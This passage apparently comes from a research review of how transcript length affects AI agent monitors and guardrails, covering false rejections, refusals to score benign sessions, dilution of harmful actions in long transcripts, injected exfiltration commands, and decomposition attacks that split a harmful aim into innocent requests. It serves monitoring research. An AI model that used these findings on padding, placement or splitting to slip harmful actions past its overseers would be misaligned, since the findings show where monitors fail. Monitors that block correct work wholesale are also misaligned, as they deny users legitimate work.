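These effects are hard to measure in ordinary sessions, because long sessions also tend to involve harder tasks and different mistakes. Han and colleagues therefore built matched pairs in two simulated environments. One is a retail service desk, where an agent changes customers' orders, and the other is AppWorld, where an agent operates several apps through code.

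To make the faulty version in each pair, they took a correct plan and replaced one action that changes a record with a wrong one, such as exchanging an item for one the customer hadn't requested, changing an address nobody mentioned, or cancelling another customer's order. They tried each wrong action on a copy of the database and kept only those the system accepted, so the monitor could not rely on obvious technical errors. The correct version, or clean twin, is otherwise identical.

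Six language models then reviewed the last 1, 2, 3, 5 or 8 actions of each plan, ending with the action in question, and approved or rejected them as a block. No model saw both twins in the same call. A rejection is equivalent to a flag, so the false-rejection rate is the false-positive rate per review. To discourage needless rejections, the prompt required the monitor to name a specific fault and prohibited treating a missing tool result as evidence of error.

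These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B in the retail environment.

| Actions reviewed | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 |

The monitor had the highest catch rate when it reviewed eight actions, but at that length it rejected nearly everything, correct or not. The false-rejection rate was also high at one action, for a different reason. Llama often reported a mismatch that did not exist, and in one case it listed the requested and proposed items, which were identical, and still rejected the exchange. Adding one more action of context removed many of these mistakes.

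Stronger models also wrongly rejected more correct plans as the number of actions increased. At one action, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 98.5% of faulty retail plans and wrongly rejected only 3.2% of correct ones. At eight actions, both it and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected every plan. In AppWorld, Claude Opus 4.8's rate of wrongly rejecting correct plans rose less, from 31% to 69.5%. All six models had their highest informedness at one or two actions in both environments.

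The retail figures come from only 31 correct plans, because few retail tasks have a suitable action with at least seven others before it. The 95% interval for Llama's false-rejection rate is 9% to 36% at two actions and 79% to 98% at eight. The rates are imprecise, but the increase is far too large to be due to chance. On AppWorld, with 200 correct plans, Llama's rate rose from 32% to 81.5%.

### Missing tool results

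Longer blocks of actions come with less text in this experiment, so it doesn't show that reading more makes monitors reject more. Actions inside a block have not run yet, so they have no results. When the monitor reviews one action, it also reads the seven before it as history, along with what each tool returned. When it reviews eight as a block, it reads the same seven actions without their results. The median prompt falls from 4,927 tokens to 3,264.

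Han and colleagues used two controls to separate the effect of missing evidence from that of length, both with Llama on the retail plans. In the first, they ran the earlier actions in the block and gave the monitor the results. The false-rejection rate at eight actions fell from 93.5% to 29.0%, as Llama approved 20 correct plans that it had previously rejected and rejected none that it had previously approved. In the second, they added about 1,600 tokens of filler, labelled as irrelevant, to make the eight-action prompts as long as the one-action prompts, and the rate stayed high, at 96.8%. In retail, then, most of the increase came from the missing results rather than the amount of text.

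When the results were supplied, the catch rate at eight actions also fell, from 97% to 78%, which means much of the earlier catch rate came from rejecting everything. Informedness still rose from 0.035 to 0.490.

The monitor's stated reasons fit this explanation. In a separate run, Llama could also answer that it was unable to decide. It never gave that answer on correct retail plans at one action, but it did on 61% of them at eight, and in 18 of those 19 cases it gave the need for an observation as the reason. Having another model guess the missing results didn't help at eight actions. The false-rejection rate was 90.3% with either guessed results or meaningless text in their place.

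The explanation is weaker for AppWorld. Supplying AppWorld's results lowered Llama's false-rejection rate at eight actions from 81.5% to 62.5%, still nearly twice the 32% at one action. One reason may be that 44% of the results are empty. Meaningless text in the result field also recovered about as much informedness at eight actions as the real results did, so the content of the results may not have mattered much. The cause of the rest of the increase is unknown.

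A growing-prefix monitor usually reads actions that have already run, together with their results, so the version of the experiment that supplies results matches it more closely. In that version, Llama's false-rejection rate in retail fell from 41.9% at one action to 29.0% at eight. This doesn't suggest that longer input makes a monitor reject more harmless work, though eight actions is very few for an agent session.

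A long transcript can still lack evidence because it was compacted or because the monitor never receives a sub-agent's log. Some designers also remove results on purpose. Auto mode does this, and its false-positive rate was only 0.4% per call, so missing results don't always make a monitor reject large numbers of actions. The prompt, the threshold and the kind of action under review probably matter too.

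Results on the constructed plans also overstate how often a block monitor would reject correct work in practice. On correct retail plans that an agent had drafted itself, Llama's false-rejection rate rose from 9% at one action to 29% at three, then levelled off at 28% for five and eight. After that point, longer blocks have an advantage because they need fewer checks. Han and colleagues project that a correct eight-action draft would pass eight single-action reviews 68% of the time, four two-action reviews 52%, and one eight-action review 72%. The projection assumes a particular correlation between checks, so the small gap between 68% and 72% is weak evidence that the single review is better.

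### Separating drift from ranking loss

To test whether a better threshold would improve the results on long blocks, Han and colleagues had each model give a probability of error from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict. This let them calculate AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. These scores come from the original setup, without the missing results.

| Monitor | Retail, 2 actions | Retail, 8 actions | AppWorld, 2 actions | AppWorld, 8 actions |
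|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

All six models show ranking loss in retail. Three of them fall close to 0.5, the score for random ranking, where no threshold is of much use. In AppWorld, only the smallest model's decline between two and eight actions is clearly larger than chance would produce. The other five rejected more plans at a fixed threshold but ranked them about as well as before, which suggests drift.

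Claude Opus 4.8 in AppWorld is the clearest case. At eight actions, its ordinary verdicts had an informedness of 0.289. A threshold fitted for that length on other tasks raised this to 0.586, not far below its 0.672 at one action. The same correction helped GPT-5.6 Sol less, and its informedness still fell from 0.652 at one action to 0.360 at eight. Most of its ranking loss came between one action and two, where its AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.78.

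Examples in the prompt can also shift the threshold. Four worked examples, two approvals and two rejections, cut Llama's false-rejection rate on blocks of eight retail actions from 92% to 38% and its catch rate from 97% to 79%. The two approvals alone produced the whole drop in false rejections, and filler of the same length as the four examples changed nothing. The examples mostly made Llama approve more often, which is useful when a monitor rejects nearly everything but does not make it a better judge. Reasoning before answering helped mainly on short blocks. It raised Qwen3-32B's retail informedness from 0.52 to 0.73 at one action, but at eight actions informedness was about 0.03 with or without it.

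Training had a larger effect. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on labelled retail plans and tested it on tasks outside the training set. A version trained only on blocks of one and two actions wrongly rejected 93.5% of correct eight-action blocks. A version trained on all five lengths wrongly rejected 29% of them and caught 91.5% of the faulty ones. The training and test plans came from the same generator, so training might help less in real sessions. Even so, the result suggests that monitors need training examples as long as the input they will check.

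### Voting across block lengths

Combining short and long reviews might help if they made different mistakes. Han and colleagues tried combining the five verdicts on each action. When they rejected an action if any of its five verdicts was a rejection, informedness was 0 for every model in retail and at most 0.22 in AppWorld.

A majority vote did better, but still worse than the best single length for all six models in both environments. In retail, Llama's informedness was 0.27 with the vote and 0.60 with two-action blocks alone, while Claude Opus 4.8's was 0.65 with the vote and 0.95 with single actions. The vote also needs five times as many model calls. The longer reviews mostly err towards rejection, so their mistakes don't cancel out. Llama's false-rejection rates in retail at three, five and eight actions average 76%, and those lengths account for three of the five votes.

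Combining the scores instead of the verdicts avoided most of this damage but brought no clear gain. For the three open-weight models, the best of six rules, which included the mean, median and maximum, did about as well as the best single length and cost at least twice as much. (A rule that combines scores from different messages can cause false alarms of its own, but here all the scores concern the same action.)

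### Padded transcripts and the ledger

*Paranoid Monitors* tests long transcripts more directly, because its transcripts include executed actions and their results. The sessions come from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent has an ordinary job and may secretly pursue a harmful one. In these sessions, the agent reads a user's emails, works out how much she owes each friend, and pays them.

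The researchers added four kinds of violation. The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the right one, pays the wrong person for a role such as "Logistics Lead", splits a prohibited payment of $9,500 into three of $3,100, or pays from a budget the user had ruled out. Each harmful session has a harmless counterpart. They then lengthened the sessions with extra email and file searches to fill six length ranges, from under 10,000 tokens to over 50,000.

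Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 families read each complete session and gave it a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The main measure was the suspicion gap, the mean score of the harmful sessions minus that of the harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to about zero above 50,000 tokens. It shrank most sharply for the mistyped address and the split payment, and was small at every length for the wrong person and the forbidden budget. *Paranoid Monitors* also reports that beyond 30,000 tokens, monitors scored harmless sessions higher than harmful ones.

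A shrinking gap between harmless and harmful scores is evidence of worse separation, but it doesn't show whether false positives have increased. The gap can shrink because harmless scores rise, which means more false alarms, or because harmful scores fall, which means more misses. False positives can also increase while the gap stays the same. If every score drifts up by one point, more harmless sessions cross the threshold.

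Another problem is that the filler consisted of searches unrelated to the payments. It made up between 53% and 58% of the text in sessions above 50,000 tokens for three of the four violations. The monitor's scoring guide listed "Information gathering that serves no apparent purpose for the main task" as a sign of high suspicion, although the same prompt also included a rule that reading available information is never suspicious. A monitor that raised its score on a padded session may therefore have applied the scoring guide correctly. Real sessions are long because the task needs many steps, so the added length usually serves a purpose. This criticism does not apply to the split-payment sessions, where filler was only about 6% of the text even in the longest range.

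The proposed remedy is a ledger, a short structured record of the relevant facts. A model first reads the whole transcript under a neutral instruction to parse a log, and records facts such as the recipient the user named and the recipient the agent paid. A separate model call then reads only the ledger and gives the score. With this method, the gap stayed above 1.5 points for most violations in sessions over 50,000 tokens.

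However, the comparison gives the ledger an advantage, because the ordinary monitor had a general prompt about suspicious behaviour, while the ledger had a separate extraction prompt for each violation. The prompt for the mistyped address included an instruction to verify the recipient. In three of the four cases, the extraction prompt also required a pass or fail verdict, so the judgement was already made in the first step. In the fourth case, the split payment, the first step only listed the payments, and the second step sometimes missed the pattern and scored it too low.

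A fairer test would put the same specific question to a monitor that reads the transcript in one call. Without that, we can't tell how much of the gain came from splitting the work and how much from telling the monitor what to look for. The result suggests the models could find the relevant fact in 50,000 tokens when the prompt pointed them to it.

The neutral wording also reduced refusals. As an ordinary monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 often treated the split-payment sessions as a request to help with money laundering and refused to score them. It refused all of them below 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of those above. If the surrounding software counts a refusal as a flag, any harmless session the monitor refuses to score becomes a false alarm. The ledger's second prompt has this rule, with an automatic 5 for refusal text.

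Newer models have replaced all seven of these, and 50,000 tokens is only a tenth of the length of the billing migration. The study is a reason to test whether suspicion rises with input length, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be with a current monitor on ordinary work.

### Monitors that flag less as input grows

Some classifiers change in the opposite direction as input gets longer. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 guardrails, which are classifiers that screen prompts and answers for harmful content. They placed short passages, some safe and some unsafe, among neutral Wikipedia text and increased the total length from about 250 to about 32,000 words.

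Eleven of the 15 guardrails wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe text at the greatest length than at the shortest. For the strict setting of one, Qwen3Guard-Stream, the share fell from 21.5% to 4.8%. The average false-positive rate across all 15 rose by only 1.3 percentage points. The guardrails also caught much less of the unsafe text, so these results are not a sign of better judgement.

The four guardrails that flagged more safe text also failed most often to answer in the required format. At the longest input length, between 6.5% and 40% of their outputs were unreadable, and Chen and colleagues counted these as wrong answers. An operator whose software blocks an action whenever the monitor's answer is unreadable would get the same false alarms, even though the monitor had not judged anything suspicious.

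The content of the added text seems to matter more than its length. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful queries, with and without harmless Wikipedia passages added. Adding five passages changed about 11% of the verdicts, and 72% of those changes turned a correct "unsafe" into "safe". One passage was enough for most of the effect, and using up to ten added little. Neutral encyclopedia text apparently makes a "safe" verdict more likely, while unexplained searches or actions without results may make a flag more likely. That would explain the opposite results, although no experiment has compared these kinds of added text on the same monitor.

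The effect of length also depends on the model. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested seven monitors on agent transcripts of 2 to 64 turns, giving them pairs of transcripts and the rule to apply. Their average accuracy declined smoothly with length, but no single monitor followed the average. Two that were nearly perfect on short transcripts were barely better than chance on long ones, and nothing in their short-transcript results predicted the drop. Accuracy combines false alarms and misses, so these figures indicate that monitors were worse at telling violations from harmless work in longer transcripts, but they don't show which type of error increased.

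A growing-prefix monitor can also keep false alarms low, at least in short sessions. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) used a language model to compare each step with the task the user had authorised, and fixed formulas to turn the model's answers into a running score. With the two larger models, at least 95.8% of harmless sessions in each test set finished without an alarm, even though the monitor checked after every step. By contrast, a monitor that reviewed only single steps, under its own fixed procedure, raised an alarm in nearly 97% of harmless sessions because it treated careful checking as a reason to intervene. The sessions averaged only 7.9 steps, so neither result is strong evidence about sessions with hundreds of messages.

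### Few false-positive rates by session length

Very few published false-positive rates for agent monitors are given separately for short and long sessions. Anthropic reports a single rate of 0.4% for auto mode across 10,000 calls, and METR reports a single rate of 5% across transcripts of all lengths. An average can hide a much higher rate in long sessions. For example, if 95% of calls come from short sessions with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, and 5% come from long sessions with a rate of 4.2%, the overall rate is 0.4%.

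One reason for the gap may be the amount of data required. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the false-positive rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% per message, an operator needs about 23,500 harmless messages from short sessions and as many from long ones, assuming errors are independent. False flags cluster within sessions, so the real requirement is higher, and somebody has to confirm that the messages are harmless.

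An operator could learn more from the same data with a matched design. The monitor would score the same harmless action from late in a real session several times, with the 10, 100 or 1,000 messages before it and their results intact. Any change in the score would come from the added history. Doing the same with harmful actions would show whether longer input shifts the monitor's scores overall or makes it worse at ranking harmful actions above harmless ones.

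## Whether longer input makes a monitor overlook harm

Longer input can also make a monitor overlook harm. Suppose that at message 500 of the billing migration, the agent sends the customer records to an outside address with one 500-token command, and every other message is harmless. A per-message monitor reads that command by itself, while a whole-trajectory monitor reads it as 0.1% of a 500,000-token session and may give the session a low score because nearly everything in it looks fine.

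The surrounding text can therefore lower the score of a harmful action as well as raise the score of a harmless one.

As with false alarms, a monitor that catches less on long input may have drifted or may have become worse at ranking. In the earlier bell-curve example, if long input lowers every score by 1, the catch rate drops from 84% to 50% and the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 0.1%. Lowering the threshold by 1 restores both rates. If long input lowers only the harmful scores by 1, the catch rate also drops to 50%, but the false-positive rate stays at 2.3% and no threshold restores both rates. Telling these cases apart therefore requires both the catch rate and the false-positive rate at the same length.

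### How harmless text dilutes a harmful passage

In guardrail tests by Chen and colleagues, the catch rate fell by an average of about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The drop ranged from 15 points for GPT-OSS-SafeGuard to 86 for WildGuard, which caught almost nothing at the longest length.

Other inputs contained only the unsafe passage, repeated until the text was long enough, to separate the effect of dilution from that of length.

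| Input | Caught at 250 words | Caught at 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage among Wikipedia text | 76% | 25% |
| The unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85% | 68% |

Length alone caused an 18-point drop, about a third of the 51-point drop with Wikipedia text. Dilution seems to account for most of the rest.

Chen and colleagues then examined the internal workings of six of the guardrails. When a language model produces a verdict, it spreads a fixed amount of weight, called attention, over everything it has read. Between the shortest and the longest inputs, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five. The model's score for "unsafe" also fell relative to its score for "safe", and in many cases the verdict changed from unsafe to safe. Neither effect occurred with the repeated passages. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe passage,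 the average catch rate of the six guardrails rose from 48% to 70%.

The type of filler made some difference. With code around the passage, the average catch rate of the six fell from 84% to 49%, and with real chatbot conversations, it fell from 69% to 27%.

Splitting the input restored much of the lost performance. Chen and colleagues cut long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checked each piece separately and flagged the whole text if any piece was flagged. At 32,000 words, this raised F1, a score that combines catch rate and precision, from 40% to 79%. But a text of that length makes at least 63 pieces. If each check had a 1% false-positive rate and errors were independent, 63 checks would give a safe text a 47% chance of being flagged. F1 understates this problem when unsafe text is common in the test set.

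These guardrails are small models trained mostly on short text, and their longest input is less than a tenth the length of the billing migration. General-purpose models are built for longer input, but Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found that 18 of them also became less reliable as input grew, even on simple tasks.

### Coding transcripts of 800,000 tokens

The most direct test on agent transcripts is Martin and Roger's *Classifier Context Rot* (2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as monitors, with several settings for how much the models reasoned before answering. The prompt, which resembled one that Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact, listed kinds of harmful behaviour and asked for a yes-or-no verdict on the whole transcript.

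The first test set has obvious attacks. Martin and Roger took a clean transcript from Claude Code and added a malicious instruction to one of the agent's shell commands. The instruction either sent the user's data to an outside address or downloaded a script and ran it. The second set is subtler and consists of transcripts from the MonitorBench collection in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall, padded with clean Claude Code transcripts.

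When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity preceded the MonitorBench attacks, the monitors missed them 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying miss rates. A doubling could mean a rise from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%. The monitor with the 30-fold increase must have missed at most 3.3% of the attacks in the original transcripts, so it was very good on short input.

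The monitors also had the most trouble with attacks in the middle of a transcript. For a monitor without extended reasoning, the detection rate fell to 5% when 500,000 tokens came before the MonitorBench transcript and 100,000 came after it. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also caught fewer attacks, but its decline was much smaller. In long transcripts, every monitor sometimes missed even the obvious attacks.

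The weak point in this evidence is that Martin and Roger did not measure the false-positive rate precisely. They only adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of clean transcripts. If the monitors became more lenient about everything as transcripts grew, their false-positive rate on long transcripts may have been close to zero, and a stricter prompt might recover some of the missed attacks. The monitors gave yes-or-no verdicts rather than scores, so AUC cannot be calculated. The experiment therefore shows that a monitor with a fixed prompt misses more attacks in longer transcripts, but not how much of the increase comes from the monitor becoming more lenient overall.

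The padding also came from separate sessions joined end to end. This gives a monitor less reason to connect a firewall change to the 800,000 tokens before it than it would have in one continuous session. It's unclear whether this makes the attack easier or harder to notice.

### What helped and what did not

More reasoning usually raised the catch rate. But Claude Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning budget when it had one, and a larger budget did not raise GPT-5.4's catch rate on MonitorBench attacks preceded by padding.

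After each tool call, Martin and Roger also inserted a reminder for the monitor to look for malicious actions. They tried this because the models could spot an obvious attack if the transcript stopped right after it. The reminders helped with the obvious attacks, but not with the MonitorBench attacks when there were 300,000 tokens of padding on each side.

A third remedy was to check at several points during the session, each time with the full transcript so far. More frequent checks helped because one of them was more likely to come soon after the attack. This gives growing-prefix monitoring an advantage over a single verdict at the end. A growing-prefix monitor that checks after every message reads each action once as the newest thing in the transcript, whereas most actions are in the middle of the transcript by the time of a single final verdict.

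This advantage comes with more false alarms, as well as the extra work of rereading the transcript. At a false-positive rate of 2% per check, 20 independent checks would flag 33% of harmless sessions, though overlapping checks should flag fewer. A fair comparison would give both designs the same false-positive rate per session, so the one that checks more often would need a stricter threshold.

Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on 65,000-token monitoring tasks, using two kinds of synthetic data. The first consisted of real transcripts with one-line attacks inserted, much like the test set of obvious attacks. Training on it greatly improved results on that set but did not produce a statistically significant gain on MonitorBench attacks with padding in front. The second kind replaced the transcripts with artificial records, such as a log of company spending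 and a policy on who needs approval for what. It helped slightly with the obvious attacks but made the model worse on MonitorBench. Making the artificial records more varied did not help.

Martin and Roger's first dataset, like Han and colleagues' mixed-length training blocks, worked well on a test that resembled the training data. The dataset may have taught the model to notice one kind of out-of-place command, which is much easier than learning to judge long sessions.

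### Newer models

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the 800,000-token tests on those models. The 2-to-30 range should therefore not be treated as current. Newer models may handle long transcripts better, but an operator would have to test that.

Some evidence comes from newer models on shorter input, such as the ranking loss that Han and colleagues found in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol on long blocks of retail actions without tool results. Other researchers have tested models on the related task of finding the step where an agent's work went wrong. These tests cover ordinary failures, and the model is told beforehand that the session failed.

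*DeFA* (2026) describes a method for this task and tests it with the model GLM-5.2. The method named the exact step in 45.8% of sessions with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a longer session has more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right 3% to 9% of the time in the shorter group and 1% to 3% in the longer one. The method did much better than guessing in both groups, and better than simpler methods at every length.

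Longer sessions also contain more mistakes that turn out not to matter. The failed sessions in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had an average of 7.6 errors, only one of which was decisive, and the number of errors grew with length. The agents later repaired about 62% of the other errors. When seven models were asked directly to identify the decisive step, their average accuracy fell as sessions got longer. A monitor for harm faces a similar difficulty if a long session contains many small irregularities and one serious one. It has to notice the serious one and not mistake it for another slip that the agent will fix.

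### A length sweep from 2 to 64 turns

The two monitors that fell close to chance on long transcripts in *The Oversight Gap* were given a test that requires almost no judgement. In the test, a service holds data for many customers, and a user asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. Halfway through the session, the agent gives an address. A monitor that reads only this session can't tell whether the address belongs to the user or to another customer, because either one's address would look equally plausible.

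The monitor therefore gets a second run of the same request, in which the other customer's data is different. If the agent states a different address, its answer depends on the other customer's data, and the monitor should block it. The prompt includes this rule in full, so the monitor only has to find one value in each transcript and compare them.

The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of harmless cases that the monitor passes, so chance is 50%. Given both runs and the rule, seven models averaged 90% on single-turn exchanges and 86% on 16-turn exchanges. Given only one run, their average stayed at about 50% from 2 turns to 64, which is the correct result because one run doesn't contain the answer.

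As the input grew from 2 to 64 turns, balanced accuracy stayed level or rose by up to 9 points for five of the seven models. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, equivalent to a fall of 0.78 in informedness (twice the balanced accuracy minus one).

All seven models are now old, and the sessions were artificial. The result still matters for testing monitors, because 64 turns is not a long session. Qwen-2.5-72B failed despite being fairly large, while the small GPT-4o-mini did not lose accuracy with length, so an operator has to run the length test on the model that will do the monitoring.

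### Flagging the violation in time

A monitor can also notice harm too late, or flag the session for the wrong reason before any harm occurs. *StepShield* has a measure for this. Its sessions are coding tasks of 3 to 20 steps that language models generated from 127 patterns of real security incidents. Each harmful session has a label for the first step that breaks the rules, called $s$ here. The early intervention rate, or EIR, is

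$$\text{EIR} = \frac{\text{harmful sessions first flagged from step } s \text{ to step } s+3}{\text{harmful sessions flagged at any step}}$$

Suppose a monitor flags 90 of 100 harmful sessions. Its first flag comes before the violation in 10 sessions, within the window in 60, and later in 20. Its EIR is 60 out of 90, or 0.67. The ten missed sessions don't count, so a monitor that flags very little can still have a high EIR. Multiplying the EIR by the catch rate gives the share of all harmful sessions that the monitor flags in time, here 60%.

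A low EIR shows that many of a monitor's catches were false alarms that happened to occur in harmful sessions. In a held-out test, a filter with 847 text patterns flagged 86% of harmful sessions, but its EIR was 0.23, slightly below the 0.24 that flagging a random step would have given. The filter mostly reacted to ordinary code before the violation, and it also flagged 78% of clean sessions. GPT-4.1-mini, reading each step with the five before it, caught 95% of harmful sessions with an EIR of 0.89 and flagged 5.6% of clean ones.

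A three-step window can be too long. The monitor reads each step before it runs, so a flag at step $s$ can prevent the violation. But if the violation is a command that deletes a database, a flag one step later is too late to prevent it and still counts as early. Pramod and colleagues avoid this problem by ending their window at the tool call that carries out the harmful goal, wherever it occurs.

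*StepShield* also reports EIR by session length, from a larger set of 1,278 sessions. GPT-4.1-mini did much worse on this set, flagging 36% of clean sessions.

| Monitor | 3–8 steps | 9–14 steps | 15–20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Pattern filter | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The language model's rate more likely fell in longer sessions because they leave more room for a late flag than because the model became less attentive. The pattern filter's rate also fell by nearly half, and lapses in attention can't explain that drop because the filter uses a fixed list of patterns. In a session of six steps, a window that runs to three steps after the violation usually covers all the remaining steps. If a monitor flagged a random step from the violation onwards, the flag would fall within the window about 95% of the time in the shortest group and about 54% of the time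 in the longest.

Late flags were common in this set. GPT-4.1-mini's EIR rose from 0.34 with a one-step window to 0.59 with three steps and 0.91 with ten.

The model's EIR was 0.68 when the violation came in the first quarter of a session and 0.49 when it came in the last quarter. Room for late flags doesn't fully explain this, because little of the session remains after a violation in the last quarter. Premature flags are one possible reason, since a later violation has more harmless steps before it. Either way, EIR by length is a poor measure of how many violations a monitor overlooks, because it leaves out the sessions that the monitor never flags.

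### How much history to show

If dilution causes misses, a monitor might do better with less history. *StepShield* tested this by giving GPT-4.1-mini the current step with none, three, five or all of the steps before it. The last column is the catch rate multiplied by EIR.

| Earlier steps shown | Catch rate | EIR | Harmful sessions flagged in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 0.52 | 30% |
| Three | 60% | 0.56 | 34% |
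| Five | 62% | 0.59 | 37% |
| All | 60% | 0.55 | 33% |

Including five earlier steps gave the best result on every measure, ahead of both no history and the full history. The full history also took longer to process, 850 milliseconds per check compared with 710.

The differences are small. With 639 harmful sessions, each figure in the last column has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points either way. Comparisons between rows are somewhat more precise because every row uses the same sessions, but the gap between 37% and 33% could still be chance. The gain from no history to five steps is more likely to be real. *StepShield* doesn't give the false-positive rate for each window, so the monitor may have caught more harm just because it flagged more often. "All" means at most 19 earlier steps here, far too few to show what happens after hundreds.

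In another comparison, reading the whole session was clearly better. Pramod and colleagues tested sessions in which a tool result, such as an email, contains a malicious instruction and the agent obeys it. Both of their monitors were based on Gemma 4 and rated the agent's current action, but one read only the current message and the other read the whole session up to that point. They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless sessions, which makes the comparison fair per session even though both monitors check repeatedly.

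The monitor that read only the current message caught 81.5% of the harmful sessions, and the one that read the full history caught 99.7%. The share with a first flag inside the harm window rose from 62% to 95%. These sessions are far shorter than the transcripts in Martin and Roger's tests, so dilution had little opportunity to reduce detection.

Session history probably helps here because an action such as a bank transfer is harmful only if the user didn't ask for it, and the request is at the start of the session. A window of the last five steps would soon no longer include that request. Auto mode's filtered view shortens the transcript but keeps what the user asked for.

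## Harm spread over several messages

Each transcript in the dilution tests contained a harmful action that the monitor had to notice among everything else, but a distributed attack may contain no single harmful action. In the billing migration, for example, three ordinary-looking steps combined to publish the customers' records.

### Harm that exists only in the combination

Pramod and colleagues define the case in which a user splits a harmful aim $h$ into requests $q_1,\dots,q_k$:

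$$q_1 \cup \dots \cup q_k \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models h \ \text{ for every } i$$

The symbol $\models$ means "is enough to achieve". All the requests together are enough to achieve the aim, but no single request is. The same definition applies to steps an agent chooses by itself.

Harm can be spread over several messages even if one of them looks suspicious on its own. For example, stealing a company's staff passwords doesn't by itself empty the company's bank account, but any monitor should flag it. Under a stricter definition, a monitor would infer a probability of harm close to zero from any single message, but close to 1 from the whole history.

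To see what the strict version means for a per-message monitor, suppose the migration uses two storage folders, A and B. In one message the agent exports the customer records to one of them, and in another it makes one of them public. The session is harmful if these are the same folder and harmless otherwise.

| Records go to | Public folder | Share of harmless sessions | Share of harmful sessions |
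|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 1/2 |
| A | B | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | A | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | B | 0 | 1/2 |

The agent exports to A in half of the harmless sessions and in half of the harmful ones, and it makes A public equally often in both. If the base rate is $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{export to A}) = \frac{\tfrac12 b}{\tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 (1-b)} = b$$

The other messages give the same result. If 2% of sessions are harmful, an ideal per-message monitor scores every message 2%, so every session gets the same two scores. No rule for combining those scores can separate harmful sessions from harmless ones, and the AUC is exactly 0.5. A monitor that reads both messages together has an AUC of 1.

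This proof depends on each score being the probability of harm given that message. A scorer that gives 1 to any message about folder A and 0 to any message about folder B would be useless for judging harm, but its scores show which folder each message names. A rule that checks whether the two scores match then separates the sessions perfectly, and taking the lower score gives an AUC of 0.75. The usual rule, which flags a session if any score is high enough, does worse than chance because it flags every harmless session and only half of the harmful ones. Per-message outputs can therefore be enough if they describe the messages and the rule that combines them determines whether the session is harmful.

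Information theorists study a general version of this problem. In *On Binary Distributed Hypothesis Testing*, Haim and Kochman (2018) consider two observers who each see one of two long random sequences. Each observer sends a summary of limited length to a third party, who must decide between two hypotheses about how closely the sequences are related. Even with summaries of negligible length, the chance of error can fall exponentially as the sequences grow if at least one sequence looks different by itself under the two hypotheses. Summaries that short can't achieve this if each sequence looks the same by itself under both hypotheses. A suspicion score from 1 to 10 is also a very short summary of a 500-token message, though the theorem isn't about language models.

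Most real attacks probably leave evidence in some of their messages. If exports to A were slightly more common in harmful sessions, each score would be weak evidence of harm, and a suitable rule could add up that evidence.

### Sequential monitors for split-up requests

Pramod and colleagues took their split-up requests from DecomposedHarm, a collection that Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) created for *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. To build it, they rewrote harmful agent tasks from an older test set as series of innocent-looking requests, which people then checked. The agent-task part has 582 harmful series and 583 harmless ones. The harmful series contain 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven, and each has a label marking the request at which the harmful aim becomes achievable. In 479 of them, that is the last request.

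Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues proposed a monitor that reads the user's requests so far, estimates the probability of harmful intent after each new one, and halts the session when that probability crosses a threshold. They tested ten models. A small model prompted with worked examples, or told to reason step by step, did better than reasoning models and cost far less. Inserting unrelated harmless requests between the harmful ones made the attacks harder to recognise.

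The data contained only the user's side of each conversation. A flag at any point up to the labelled request counted as a catch, so a monitor that flagged the first request got full credit, even if that request was a plain web search.

Pramod and colleagues added the agent's side using the language model Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which wrote the agent's replies and tool calls and made up the tool results. The resulting sessions average about 30 messages. A second version of the harmful sessions fills about half of the gaps with harmless requests and averages 42 messages. The benchmark also includes the injection sessions described earlier, in which an email or other tool result contains a malicious instruction.

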